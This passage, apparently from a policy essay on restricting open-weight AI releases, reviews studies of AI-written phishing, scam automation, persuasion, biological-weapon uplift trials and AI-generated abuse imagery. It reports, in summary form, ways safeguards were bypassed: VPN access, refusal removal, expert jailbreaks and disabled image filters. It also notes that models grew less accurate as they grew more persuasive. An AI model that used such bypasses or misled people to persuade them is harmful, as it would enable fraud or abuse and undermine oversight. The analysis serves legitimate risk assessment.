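*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of personalised phishing emails. It covered 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, as part of the university's regular phishing training. For each employee with a public presence online, language models summarised web search results about them and wrote an email based on the summary.

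The table shows the share of people who clicked.

| Trial | AI-written emails | Emails by skilled people | Ordinary phishing emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 112 participants | 30–44% | 69–79% | 19–28% |
| 2024, 101 participants | 54% | 54% | 12% |
| 2025, 108 older adults | 11%, after one to three emails each | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2026, 7,741 university staff | 10.0% | 24.2% | 3.7–4.1% |

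The rows are hard to compare. The 2024 trial had only about 25 people in each group. In the 2026 trial, the university had warned its staff to expect phishing emails and told them to delete anything suspicious, which probably lowered every figure. The trial with older adults had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI made the emails more dangerous.

The two most recent comparisons with skilled people also disagree. AI matched the experts in the 2024 study, but an expert did more than twice as well as AI in the 2026 study. The choice of models probably explains part of the difference. Czybik and colleagues used open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters because they assumed the attacker wanted to leave no traces with a hosted service. When they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles. They also had only 99 deliveries of the expert's emails, so the true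 click rate for those could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation nearly triples the click rate, but this estimate is probably too high. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public presence online, while most people who received a generic one had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with a public presence, who clicked about 7% of the time if AI had written the email and about 5% if a person had. Compared with this group, personalisation multiplied the click rate by one and a half to two.

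More information about the recipients did not make the emails more effective. People with the longest profiles clicked on personalised emails 6.3% of the time, hardly more often than on generic ones. The model tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the concrete details.

AI's clearest advantage is its low cost. In the university trial, its personalised phishing emails were fairly good, though not as well written as the expert's, and cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. The expert spent seven minutes on each email, or about half an hour of skilled work per click.

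How much this helps an attacker depends on the crime. If each recipient independently has a probability p of clicking, the chance that at least one of n recipients clicks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of a company's 50 employees has an independent 4% chance of clicking a phishing link, the chance that at least one clicks is 87%. If each has a 10% chance, it is over 99%. An attacker who needs only one click to get into a network therefore gains little from personalisation. Personalisation helps a fraudster more, because each additional victim brings in more money.

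A click alone often does not compromise a computer, because security software checks links and prevents automatic downloads, according to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026). The victim usually also has to type in a password or approve a payment, and none of these trials measured how many people would have done so.

### Scams that last for weeks

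Some of the costliest frauds depend on long conversations. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks and then recommends a fake investment. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many of these scams from guarded compounds and force trafficked people to do the writing. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, more than to any other kind of online crime.

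In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and built their trust, mostly by following scripts. A small senior group then took over to take the victims' money.

The researchers also tested whether AI could build trust. They asked 22 volunteers to chat by text with two partners every day for a week, without revealing that one of them was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

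The experiment shows that a model can keep up a false friendship for a week, but it is weak evidence that models outperform real scammers. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which may explain some of the difference. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

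By 2025, Gressel and colleagues had heard of groups that automated the first contact with victims, but not of any that had automated the whole scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model.

### What the fraud figures leave out

The FBI's 2025 figures were the first to count AI-related complaints separately. The FBI received 22,364 of these complaints, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

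Interpol estimates that AI plays a part in over half of cybercrime in Africa (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol*). Regional differences alone are unlikely to explain the gap between this estimate and the FBI's 2%. The FBI's figure depends on complaints that mention AI, and victims often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote a message. The FBI says its total may be too low.

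Neither figure covers which models criminals used, but interviews by Gressel and colleagues provide rare evidence. All 34 insiders they asked about AI from 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT, a closed service. Their managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. This is evidence against blaming open-weight models for these scams, though it comes from one type of fraud and may already be out of date.

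Developers' own misuse reports have the opposite gap. A developer can report only what it sees on its own service, so these reports will always contain more cases involving closed models than downloaded ones. Heiding and Lermen note, for example, that OpenAI says it has disrupted more than forty malicious networks that used its models.

The FBI's figures show that the number of phishing attempts is a poor guide to the harm. Phishing was the most common complaint, at 191,561 cases, but direct losses averaged only about $1,100. The FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, and losses averaged about $123,000.

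### Why hardening does little

To train a model not to help with phishing, a developer would have to teach it to recognise phishing emails. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 emails through a university's commercial mail filter, it flagged only one, even though it had far more information than a model would. Some people also need phishing emails for honest reasons, as the university did for its staff training.

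Scammers can also divide their work into parts that are harmless on their own. The workers in the compounds mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, improve their tone and draft chat replies. An export company might ask for the same help with its correspondence. In terms of the misuse-use formula, a safeguard that blocked these requests would stop about as much honest use as fraud.

Filters have the same difficulty with long conversations. Gressel and colleagues tested three common filters on artificial scam dialogues. The best of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 98% of tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands for money. None of the three correctly identified any romance-baiting conversations, because the early stages consist of friendly talk.

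Refusals have some effect when the criminal purpose is obvious. Heiding and Lermen tried several kinds of request on six models and found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied least often. The other four, which included open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek, each complied with at least one kind of request at least 70% of the time. For an open-weight model, a good result on this test would last only until someone removed the refusals.

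Restricting a new model would not take away attackers' ability to write phishing emails either, because the small models in the university trial are already public and run on a single chip. A better model might close some of the gap with the human expert, but attackers can already send thousands of personalised emails for about $120.

### Watching users and protecting victims

Despite these difficulties, Anderljung and Hazell see a case for limited restriction. They suggest offering advanced language models only through a hosted service that logs suspicious requests, so that the developer can investigate or restrict users who repeatedly produce text suited to spear phishing. An account that writes 4,000 conference invitations to strangers under several invented names deserves a closer look, even though a single invitation would be unremarkable.

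Such monitoring could be especially useful against long scams, where one account might be courting dozens of people at once. Gressel and colleagues also recommend looking for patterns across whole conversations, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments.

However, scam compounds' use of ChatGPT suggests that monitoring is far from sufficient. They used it daily even though it was a hosted service. Most of the insiders said that workers reached it through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Workers also pasted text in and out by hand, and senior staff handled the request for money, so the developer might never have seen the incriminating part. Better monitoring could catch more of this, but it would also push some criminals towards downloaded models.

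Anderljung and Hazell think measures that limit the harm later on may be the most effective. The table compares the main options.

| Defence | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a hosted model | Repeated suspicious use by one account | Criminals can switch to a downloaded model |
| Mail filtering | Campaigns that reuse senders or links | A new, well-written message looks ordinary |
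| Sender authentication | Messages from people who pretend to be someone else | A thief may be using the real person's account |
| Stronger login | Use of a stolen password | It does not stop a victim from sending money |
| Payment checks | Unusual transfers | A deceived customer may insist on paying |

All but the first of these measures work the same way whether a person, a closed model or an open-weight model wrote the message. They also complement one another. The university's filter could have blocked the trial emails once it learned the senders' names, and a login that requires a second proof of identity can stop a thief who has the password.

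Payment checks can protect people when every earlier defence has failed. One participant in the trial with older adults, a retired physician aged 85, had recently avoided losing money in a real scam because his bank declined the transaction. Rules about who bears the loss can encourage such checks. Anderljung and Hazell point to an American law that lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives card companies a reason to invest in security. Cryptocurrency payments often involve no bank that could refuse them, which may be one reason romance-baiting scammers prefer them.

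### Propaganda

The best evidence on political persuasion comes from an experiment published in *Science* on December 4, 2025 (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*). According to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, over 76,000 people took part. They talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, and the researchers then compared their opinions with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

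Adapting the argument to the individual changed its effect by less than one percentage point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Models also became less accurate as they became more persuasive, perhaps because they ran out of reliable facts. Personal details may matter more in phishing than in political persuasion because they make a false sender believable.

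The most important result for release decisions is that additional training on successful conversations increased persuasiveness more than model size did. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but with that training, a small open-weight model matched or exceeded much larger frontier models. A propagandist without a frontier model could therefore train a small one instead, so withholding the larger model would do little to reduce their ability to persuade.

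It is uncertain how dangerous AI persuasion is in practice. AISI finds little evidence that anyone is using conversational AI for malicious persuasion on a large scale. The strongest persuasive effects came from long discussions that people might not choose to have outside an experiment. A propagandist would still need accounts that look genuine.

### When fraud would justify restriction

Phishing is a weak reason to withhold a model's weights. It is very common and can ruin individual victims, but the ability to write phishing messages can't be separated from the ability to write ordinary ones, published models already have it, and the best defences don't depend on who controls the model. The same is true of propaganda, and the evidence that it causes harm is weaker.

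Fully automated personal fraud would be more serious. If a system could find victims, court hundreds of them at once and collect the money without human help, the number of scams would no longer depend on how many workers a criminal group could recruit or imprison. Open weights would matter more here than in phishing, because they remove the price of access, which insiders named as the main obstacle, and the risk that a developer closes the account.

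Even then, withholding the next model would help only if criminals could not do the same with existing ones. The models that befriended the volunteers date from 2024 and early 2025, and much better ones are now available to download. If criminals achieve full automation by building better software around those, restricting new models will come too late to prevent it. The case for restriction would be much stronger if a model had a decisive new ability, such as handling the final demand for money as well as an experienced scammer does. Developers could test for that before release. Showing afterwards that a particular release had increased fraud would be harder, as long as police records do not identify the models that criminals use.

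## How worrying are biological and chemical weapons?

A single successful attack with an AI-assisted biological or chemical weapon could kill a great many people, whereas AI-assisted fraud is common but usually does limited harm. There is little documented harm from AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons, so the argument for withholding weights rests more on tests, trials and estimates than on a record of attacks.

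One of the best-known warnings came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company. Its program, MegaSyn, proposes molecules that might work as medicines and normally uses toxicity data to avoid dangerous side effects. In 2021, the company's researchers had it look for toxic molecules similar to a notorious nerve agent instead. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, it listed 40,000 substances in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, including the nerve agent itself, other known chemical weapons and many new substances that might be toxic. The team published the episode as a warning in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022).

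The demonstration showed how similar a search for medicines is to a search for poisons, but it produced only a list of molecules. To turn one into a weapon, someone would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance without being poisoned, produce enough of it and find a way to use it. The new molecules were also only predictions, and an attacker would usually have little reason to risk using one when the effects of older weapons are well known. However, a new substance might escape controls that name specific chemicals.

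### Chat models and design models

Specialised design models such as MegaSyn differ from chat models in who can use them and for what. Righetti and colleagues write that biosecurity researchers initially divided the danger in two: chat models "raise the floor" by making expert knowledge available to novices, while biological design models "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design something worse than they could have before.

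The division matters for release decisions. A general chat model has an enormous number of honest users, few of whom need advanced virology. A design model may have only a few thousand users, nearly all of them scientists, so its developer can verify their identities without inconveniencing many people. Righetti and colleagues recommend these checks for powerful design models with dangerous uses.

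On the other hand, design models are much easier to build, so withholding one may not delay others for long. Three graduate students at MIT took four months to build Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to run biosecurity tests before releasing design models, but Righetti and colleagues report that developers ran such tests for fewer than 2.5% of releases.

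Coding agents are now blurring the division between chat models and biological design models. They can operate design models for people who lack the training, and they can help to undo a design model's safeguards, as the weekend experiment with Evo 2 showed. A chat model that programs well may therefore increase what the most capable actors can do, as well as what novices can do.

### Scores on written tests

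Much of the alarm about chat models began with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 multiple-choice questions that SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed with 57 virologists. The questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed, rather than textbook facts (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

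The UK AI Security Institute found much the same with its own open-ended questions. Experts scored 44% on biology troubleshooting, and by late 2025 the best models scored a little over 80%. Models had also begun to beat experts at interpreting photographs of laboratory work, which matters because a novice may not know how to describe what has gone wrong.

A model's score doesn't measure how much a person gains from using it. In another of the institute's studies, non-experts tried to write instructions for a difficult virology procedure. Those with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those with only the internet. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, that ratio would put the AI group's success rate at about 54%.

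*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of novices with and without AI models. The 57 participants worked on problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had an expert score. Almost 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

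The multiple sounds more impressive than the underlying scores. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so even the assisted novices were usually wrong. Those percentages differ by a factor of about three and a half, so the 4.16 may be a ratio of odds. Only ten people answered most of the written questions. But the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so people with more practice using AI could probably have gained more.

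### What novices gained in a laboratory

None of those participants had to do laboratory work. Before 2026, published trials of practical laboratory work had involved ten people or fewer, or had lasted only a short time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to the best AI models of summer 2025, with the safety filters off. The rest had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

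The participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them: 30 forecasters with a strong record, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

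| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast for all three core tasks | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result for all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Actual result for growing cells, one of the three | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main result. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, and their median forecast for the group with AI was 40%.

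So few people finished, however, that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. For the models and users tested, this best fits a modest benefit and nearly rules out a very large one.

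The trial may overstate what a novice could do in the real world, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process. It may also understate the help that models can give now, because they have improved a great deal since the trial and 40% of the participants with access to them never uploaded a photograph of their work.

### Is practical skill a lasting obstacle?

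This result gives a good deal of support to sceptics, who argue that the relevant information is already public, so a model that repeats it adds little. They also argue that the real obstacle is practical skill, which people learn in the lab, not from text. The internet group did about as well without a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider present precautions sufficient.

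A reanalysis of the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), weakens the argument about skill. It examined a core task in which participants first had to choose which materials to combine and how, a step they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have chosen the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. Notebooks and chat records show that many had ordered the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had gone into their last attempt with a choice that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench was up to 41%, not 21%.

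The 29 may also have been more able, so the others might not have done as well even with correct advice. But better models remove the obstacle of bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly written questions better.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to treating practical skill as one thing. Manual techniques take days to learn with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a long procedure correctly and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has written about takes years. They think the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only the basic skills, which many students already have.

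The trial fits part of this account. Many more novices learned to grow cells than the researchers had expected, but few completed all the tasks in eight weeks. Troubleshooting advice could partly replace the skills that take longest to learn, and models have beaten experts at troubleshooting in written tests. But it is still unproven that novices can use such advice to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute says that novices in its internal laboratory studies who used a model more were more likely to succeed, whereas Hong and colleagues found no such relationship.

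A small calculation shows why both sides can find comfort in the same numbers. If a project has k independent stages and the chance of success at each is s, the chance of completing it is

sᵏ

With five stages and a 30% chance of success at each, the chance of completing all five is about 0.24%. If a model made each stage 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to about 1.3%. Nearly every attempt would still fail, but success would be more than five times as likely. These figures are only an illustration, and the stages of a real project are not independent. Hong and colleagues estimated an improvement of about 1.3 times for the three core tasks together, well short of what compounding would predict.

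Nearly all this research concerns novices. A trained biologist needs less help to become dangerous, can ask better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. No published laboratory trial appears to have measured how much a model helps such a person. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says many of the most important threats will need trials that are much harder to design, and recommends piloting trials with experts now. Until researchers run trials with experts, a small effect on novices is poor evidence that a model is safe in the hands of a disaffected scientist.

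### Marking off the dangerous part of biology

Restricting all of biology would harm medicine, so any restriction needs a boundary. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) try to draw one in *BioTIER*, a set of 542 questions that 15 specialists wrote by hand and sorted into three tiers, each with a different rule.

| Tier | Content | Questions | Who should have access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | A very narrow set of topics, such as getting hold of dangerous pathogens or evading biosecurity checks | 249 | No ordinary user; developers should also leave it out of training data |
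| Dual-use research | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified scientists |
| Related biology | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

Safety doesn't have to come at the expense of science, because hardly any honest user needs the material in the narrow top tier. The UK AI Security Institute similarly observes that a misuse with few benign applications may be easier to guard against without harming useful work.

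BioTIER also measures whether models' refusals follow the boundary. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that, across 52 models, refusals in the two upper tiers ranged from under 10% of questions to almost all of them. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless questions, and cautious models that refused too much did so mostly on questions close to the boundary.

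For open-weight models, the refusal scores matter less than the tiers, because anyone can remove the refusals. A developer could use the top tier to decide what to filter out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, data filtering lasted much longer than defences added after pretraining. But that filter removed far more than the top tier covers, and nobody has shown that filtering only the top tier works as well. A capable model might work out the missing material from related biology left in its training data.

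The middle tier, dual-use research knowledge, is harder to handle because a developer cannot check whether someone running a downloaded model is a verified scientist. The developer has to give this knowledge to everyone or to no one, unless it publishes a filtered version of the model and keeps the complete one on a hosted service. Filtering protects less well for the most dangerous design models, so limiting access to them looks more promising.

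### Checks outside the model

Someone who works from a published genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. This process, called DNA synthesis screening, works the same way whether the plan came from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

Righetti and colleagues call for mandatory screening at the point where a digital plan becomes a physical object, because this is harder for a coding agent to get past than a filter inside a model. They want the companies that control remotely operated laboratories to provide similar oversight. AI can also improve screening by helping to recognise dangerous designs that don't resemble anything on existing lists.

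DNA screening achieves little if customers can turn from a careful supplier to a careless one. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes gaps in US DNA screening and in federal rules on risky research. Screening also does nothing about pathogens that already exist in laboratories. Screening is a reason to worry less about any one model, but it is not yet complete enough to make the model irrelevant. Controls on ingredients play a similar role for chemical weapons.

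### How strong is the case for restriction?

The known cases of possible misuse are few and ambiguous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls biological misuse one of the most serious risks of frontier models. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company described five cases in which users had got round its regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. The users were scientists whose work could have supported weapons development, but this does not show that they were building a weapon. These cases come only from Anthropic's own service, so their small number is weak evidence that attempts are rare.

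Parry and colleagues asked respondents how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they learned the trial's result. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would be 0.7%. If each such outbreak killed 100,000 people, a rise from 0.3% to 0.7% would mean 400 more expected deaths a year, and a pandemic could kill far more. The forecasts are guesses about something nobody has observed, and the middle half of the first answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

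The six tests for restriction come out differently for the two kinds of weapon.

| Test | Biological weapons that could cause an epidemic | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Potentially millions of deaths, because a disease spreads by itself | Many deaths, but limited by the amount made and where somebody uses it |
| Scale | Few people would try, but one success could be enough | Few people would try, and each attack needs its own supply |
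| Other defences | DNA screening has gaps, and vaccines and treatments may come too late | Controls on ingredients help; medical help may arrive too late |
| Separability | Good for the narrow top tier of text, poor for design models | Probably fairly good for specialist text, but drug designers need to predict toxicity |
| Marginal risk | Modest for novices with 2025 models, unmeasured for experts, probably rising | Little public evidence |
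| Reversibility | Nobody can call back an epidemic | The dead and injured cannot be restored, but the attack ends |

Biological weapons make the strongest case for restriction among the misuses considered so far, mainly because a developer can withhold the most dangerous material with little effect on honest users, and wrongly releasing it could do enormous harm. Chemical weapons come second because the worst harm they could cause is smaller and there is much less evidence about how much models add to the risk.

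Withholding the weights also keeps in place safeguards against biological misuse, which are improving. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems released six months apart. An expert defeated the earlier system's safeguards in ten minutes with a method that was already public. Finding a new method that worked on the later system took more than seven hours. The institute has still found a way through the safeguards of every system it has tested, so keeping a model closed makes misuse harder but does not rule it out.

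The weakest part of the case is marginal risk, meaning the risk a new model adds to that from models already available. In 2025 OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, but closed models have since improved. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic applied strict safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. SecureBio puts open-weight models only about four months behind closed ones, and the best open-weight models answer most of the dangerous questions. Withholding a new model would prevent little if it were no better at biology than those, but could prevent a great deal if it were clearly better. The developer of a clearly better model would have to decide before anyone had completed a trial, since the last one took eight weeks in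 the laboratory and about six more months to reach publication. GovAI therefore urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgently needed.

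## How worrying are sexual abuse images and deepfakes?

Many people have already used AI to make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent, whereas nobody has yet caused an epidemic with an AI model's help. Open-weight models are central to this misuse. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The harm from downloaded and altered models is better documented here than in any other class of misuse.

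Most of these models are image and video generators, which turn a written description into a picture or a clip. A deepfake is a realistic synthetic picture, video or recording of an identifiable person.

### What analysts find online

The best figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, which was 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). IWF found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, as Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

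| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | About 7,000 (inferred from the 14% rise) | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | Not included in the new figures |

The number of still images apparently fell by more than a third in 2025, so the 40% increase starts from a low year. Videos account for all of the growth in 2025. The IWF placed 65% of the AI videos in the most serious category under UK law, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI.

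AI-generated material is still a small part of the problem. The IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing realistic AI material in 2025. The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images of all kinds that year, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so about one in 640 involved such material. But the true amount is probably much larger than the IWF's counts, because offenders keep a great deal on private devices and encrypted networks that its analysts cannot see.

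Much of this synthetic material has real victims, although some people argue that synthetic images have none. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 altered models on a single dark web forum, including some that imitated identified abuse victims and child actors. The IWF describes one woman, now in her twenties, who was abused between the ages of three and eight. Offenders recorded and shared the abuse, and have since made models that imitate her. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated images from 2025 in which analysts recorded the child's sex.

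The IWF knows of no evidence for the related argument that synthetic images could give offenders a harmless substitute. It cites a 2021 survey in which 37% of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact with children after viewing abuse material. The survey makes the argument less plausible, but it cannot show that viewing the material led respondents to seek contact, and it predates today's image models.

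Realistic fakes may also slow child protection. IWF analysts can sometimes tell an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know the scene never happened. Police who don't know the victim could waste time searching for a child who does not exist.

### Imitations of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied altered image models on Hugging Face and Civitai, another website where people share models. On Civitai they found 34,439 models labelled as imitating a celebrity, which people had downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. They looked more closely at 2,083 models of real people from both sites, and 96% imitated women. Some of the targets were hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

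Those downloads don't show how many sexual images people made. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run the models, so they judged each one's purpose from its title, labels and description. About 14.5% of the celebrity models carried the label "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit one. However, Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. People can also make any number of images with one downloaded model, and the study could not cover models shared privately.

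Studies of victims need similar care. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that deepfake pornography depicts, or is associated with, about one in six of the women, but only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images online at the time. Others faced a different form of harassment, appearing on pages that placed a link to an image tool beside their portrait, or only in leftover search results.

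Most victims of sexual deepfakes are not politicians. The IWF describes a 2024 wave of these deepfakes in South Korea that reached more than 200 schools and universities. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims, and over 80% of the people police arrested were also teenagers. In the UK, children made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that these figures include images made with ordinary editing software.

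### Two attempts to harden Stable Diffusion

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in August 2022. It came with a separate filter that checked each finished picture and blanked out explicit ones. Many people who ran their own copy switched the filter off.

In November 2022 Stability AI tried a stronger defence. It trained version 2.0 on pictures from which an automated classifier had removed most explicit images. Users soon complained that the new model was bad at drawing people, partly because the classifier had also removed many harmless pictures of them. Within about two weeks, the company released version 2.1, trained on less strictly filtered pictures. Many users stayed with version 1.5, released in October, and made their altered models from that. More than two years later, version 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face,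 according to Hawkins and colleagues. It and XL, from 2023, were the site's two most popular versions.

The first defence failed because users who have the weights can bypass any external filter. The second made version 2 worse at generating explicit images, but users already had an unfiltered version that suited them better. The episode is weak evidence about whether a filtered image model would resist retraining, because hardly anyone needed to retrain version 2. It does suggest that a developer should filter the training data for its first release, or for a model so much better than its predecessors that people would not want to go back.

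Flux, an open-weight image generator that Black Forest Labs published in August 2024, was such an improvement. Uploads of celebrity imitations to Civitai jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the add-ons for Flux on the site imitated real people. Other causes may have contributed to the rise, but it suggests that a new model can increase misuse even when older ones are already in circulation.

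### Applying the tests for restriction

The severity and scale of the harm make a strong case for restriction. An image can harm a victim for life, and one offender can make thousands. The harm is also hard to reverse, because most other defences begin only after someone has found the image, and nobody can recall every copy.

Harmful uses are much easier to separate from legitimate ones here than in phishing or hacking. Child sexual abuse images are harmful whoever asks for them, but a model cannot check whether an adult consented to a sexual image, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted. A developer who leaves all sexual images out of the training data avoids having to check consent and loses only some art, medical illustration and lawful adult material. Leaving out pictures of children instead would make the model unsuitable for schoolbooks and family photographs.

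The case for restricting release is weakest on marginal risk, because models that can produce abuse images are already on many people's computers. Withholding another of the same quality would protect almost nobody. New restrictions matter mainly for better models, especially those that make realistic video. The rise from 13 videos to 3,443 in a year suggests that offenders take up new abilities quickly, though the IWF's figures do not show how many of the videos came from downloaded models. The IWF says that open models trail commercial services by several months and that the gap is narrowing.

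Some direct evidence also suggests that keeping a model closed deters offenders. IWF analysts have seen them warn one another not to use hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company might trace them. Some dark web forums ban members who try. Scam compounds, by contrast, used ChatGPT every day, probably because a request to translate a friendly message is not incriminating in itself, unlike a request for an abuse image. But the evidence of deterrence comes from communities that care a great deal about anonymity, and a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may be less careful.

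OpenAI measured the worst case for biology and hacking before release, but developers cannot easily do the same for sexual abuse images because making the test images would usually be a crime. The UK government has moved to let authorised bodies such as the IWF test models. Without such permission, developers have to rely more on choosing training data carefully.

### Training data, hosting sites and apps

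Withholding weights is only one way to reduce this misuse. The table compares three places where developers, companies or governments can act without taking useful image models away from everyone.

| Where to act | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Makes a new model bad at sexual images from its first day | Does not affect older models, and retraining may restore the ability |
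| Model-hosting sites | Removes altered models from the places where most people look | Offenders can share them privately |
| Apps and websites | Closes the easiest route for people without technical skill | Operators can move abroad, and people can still run their own copies |

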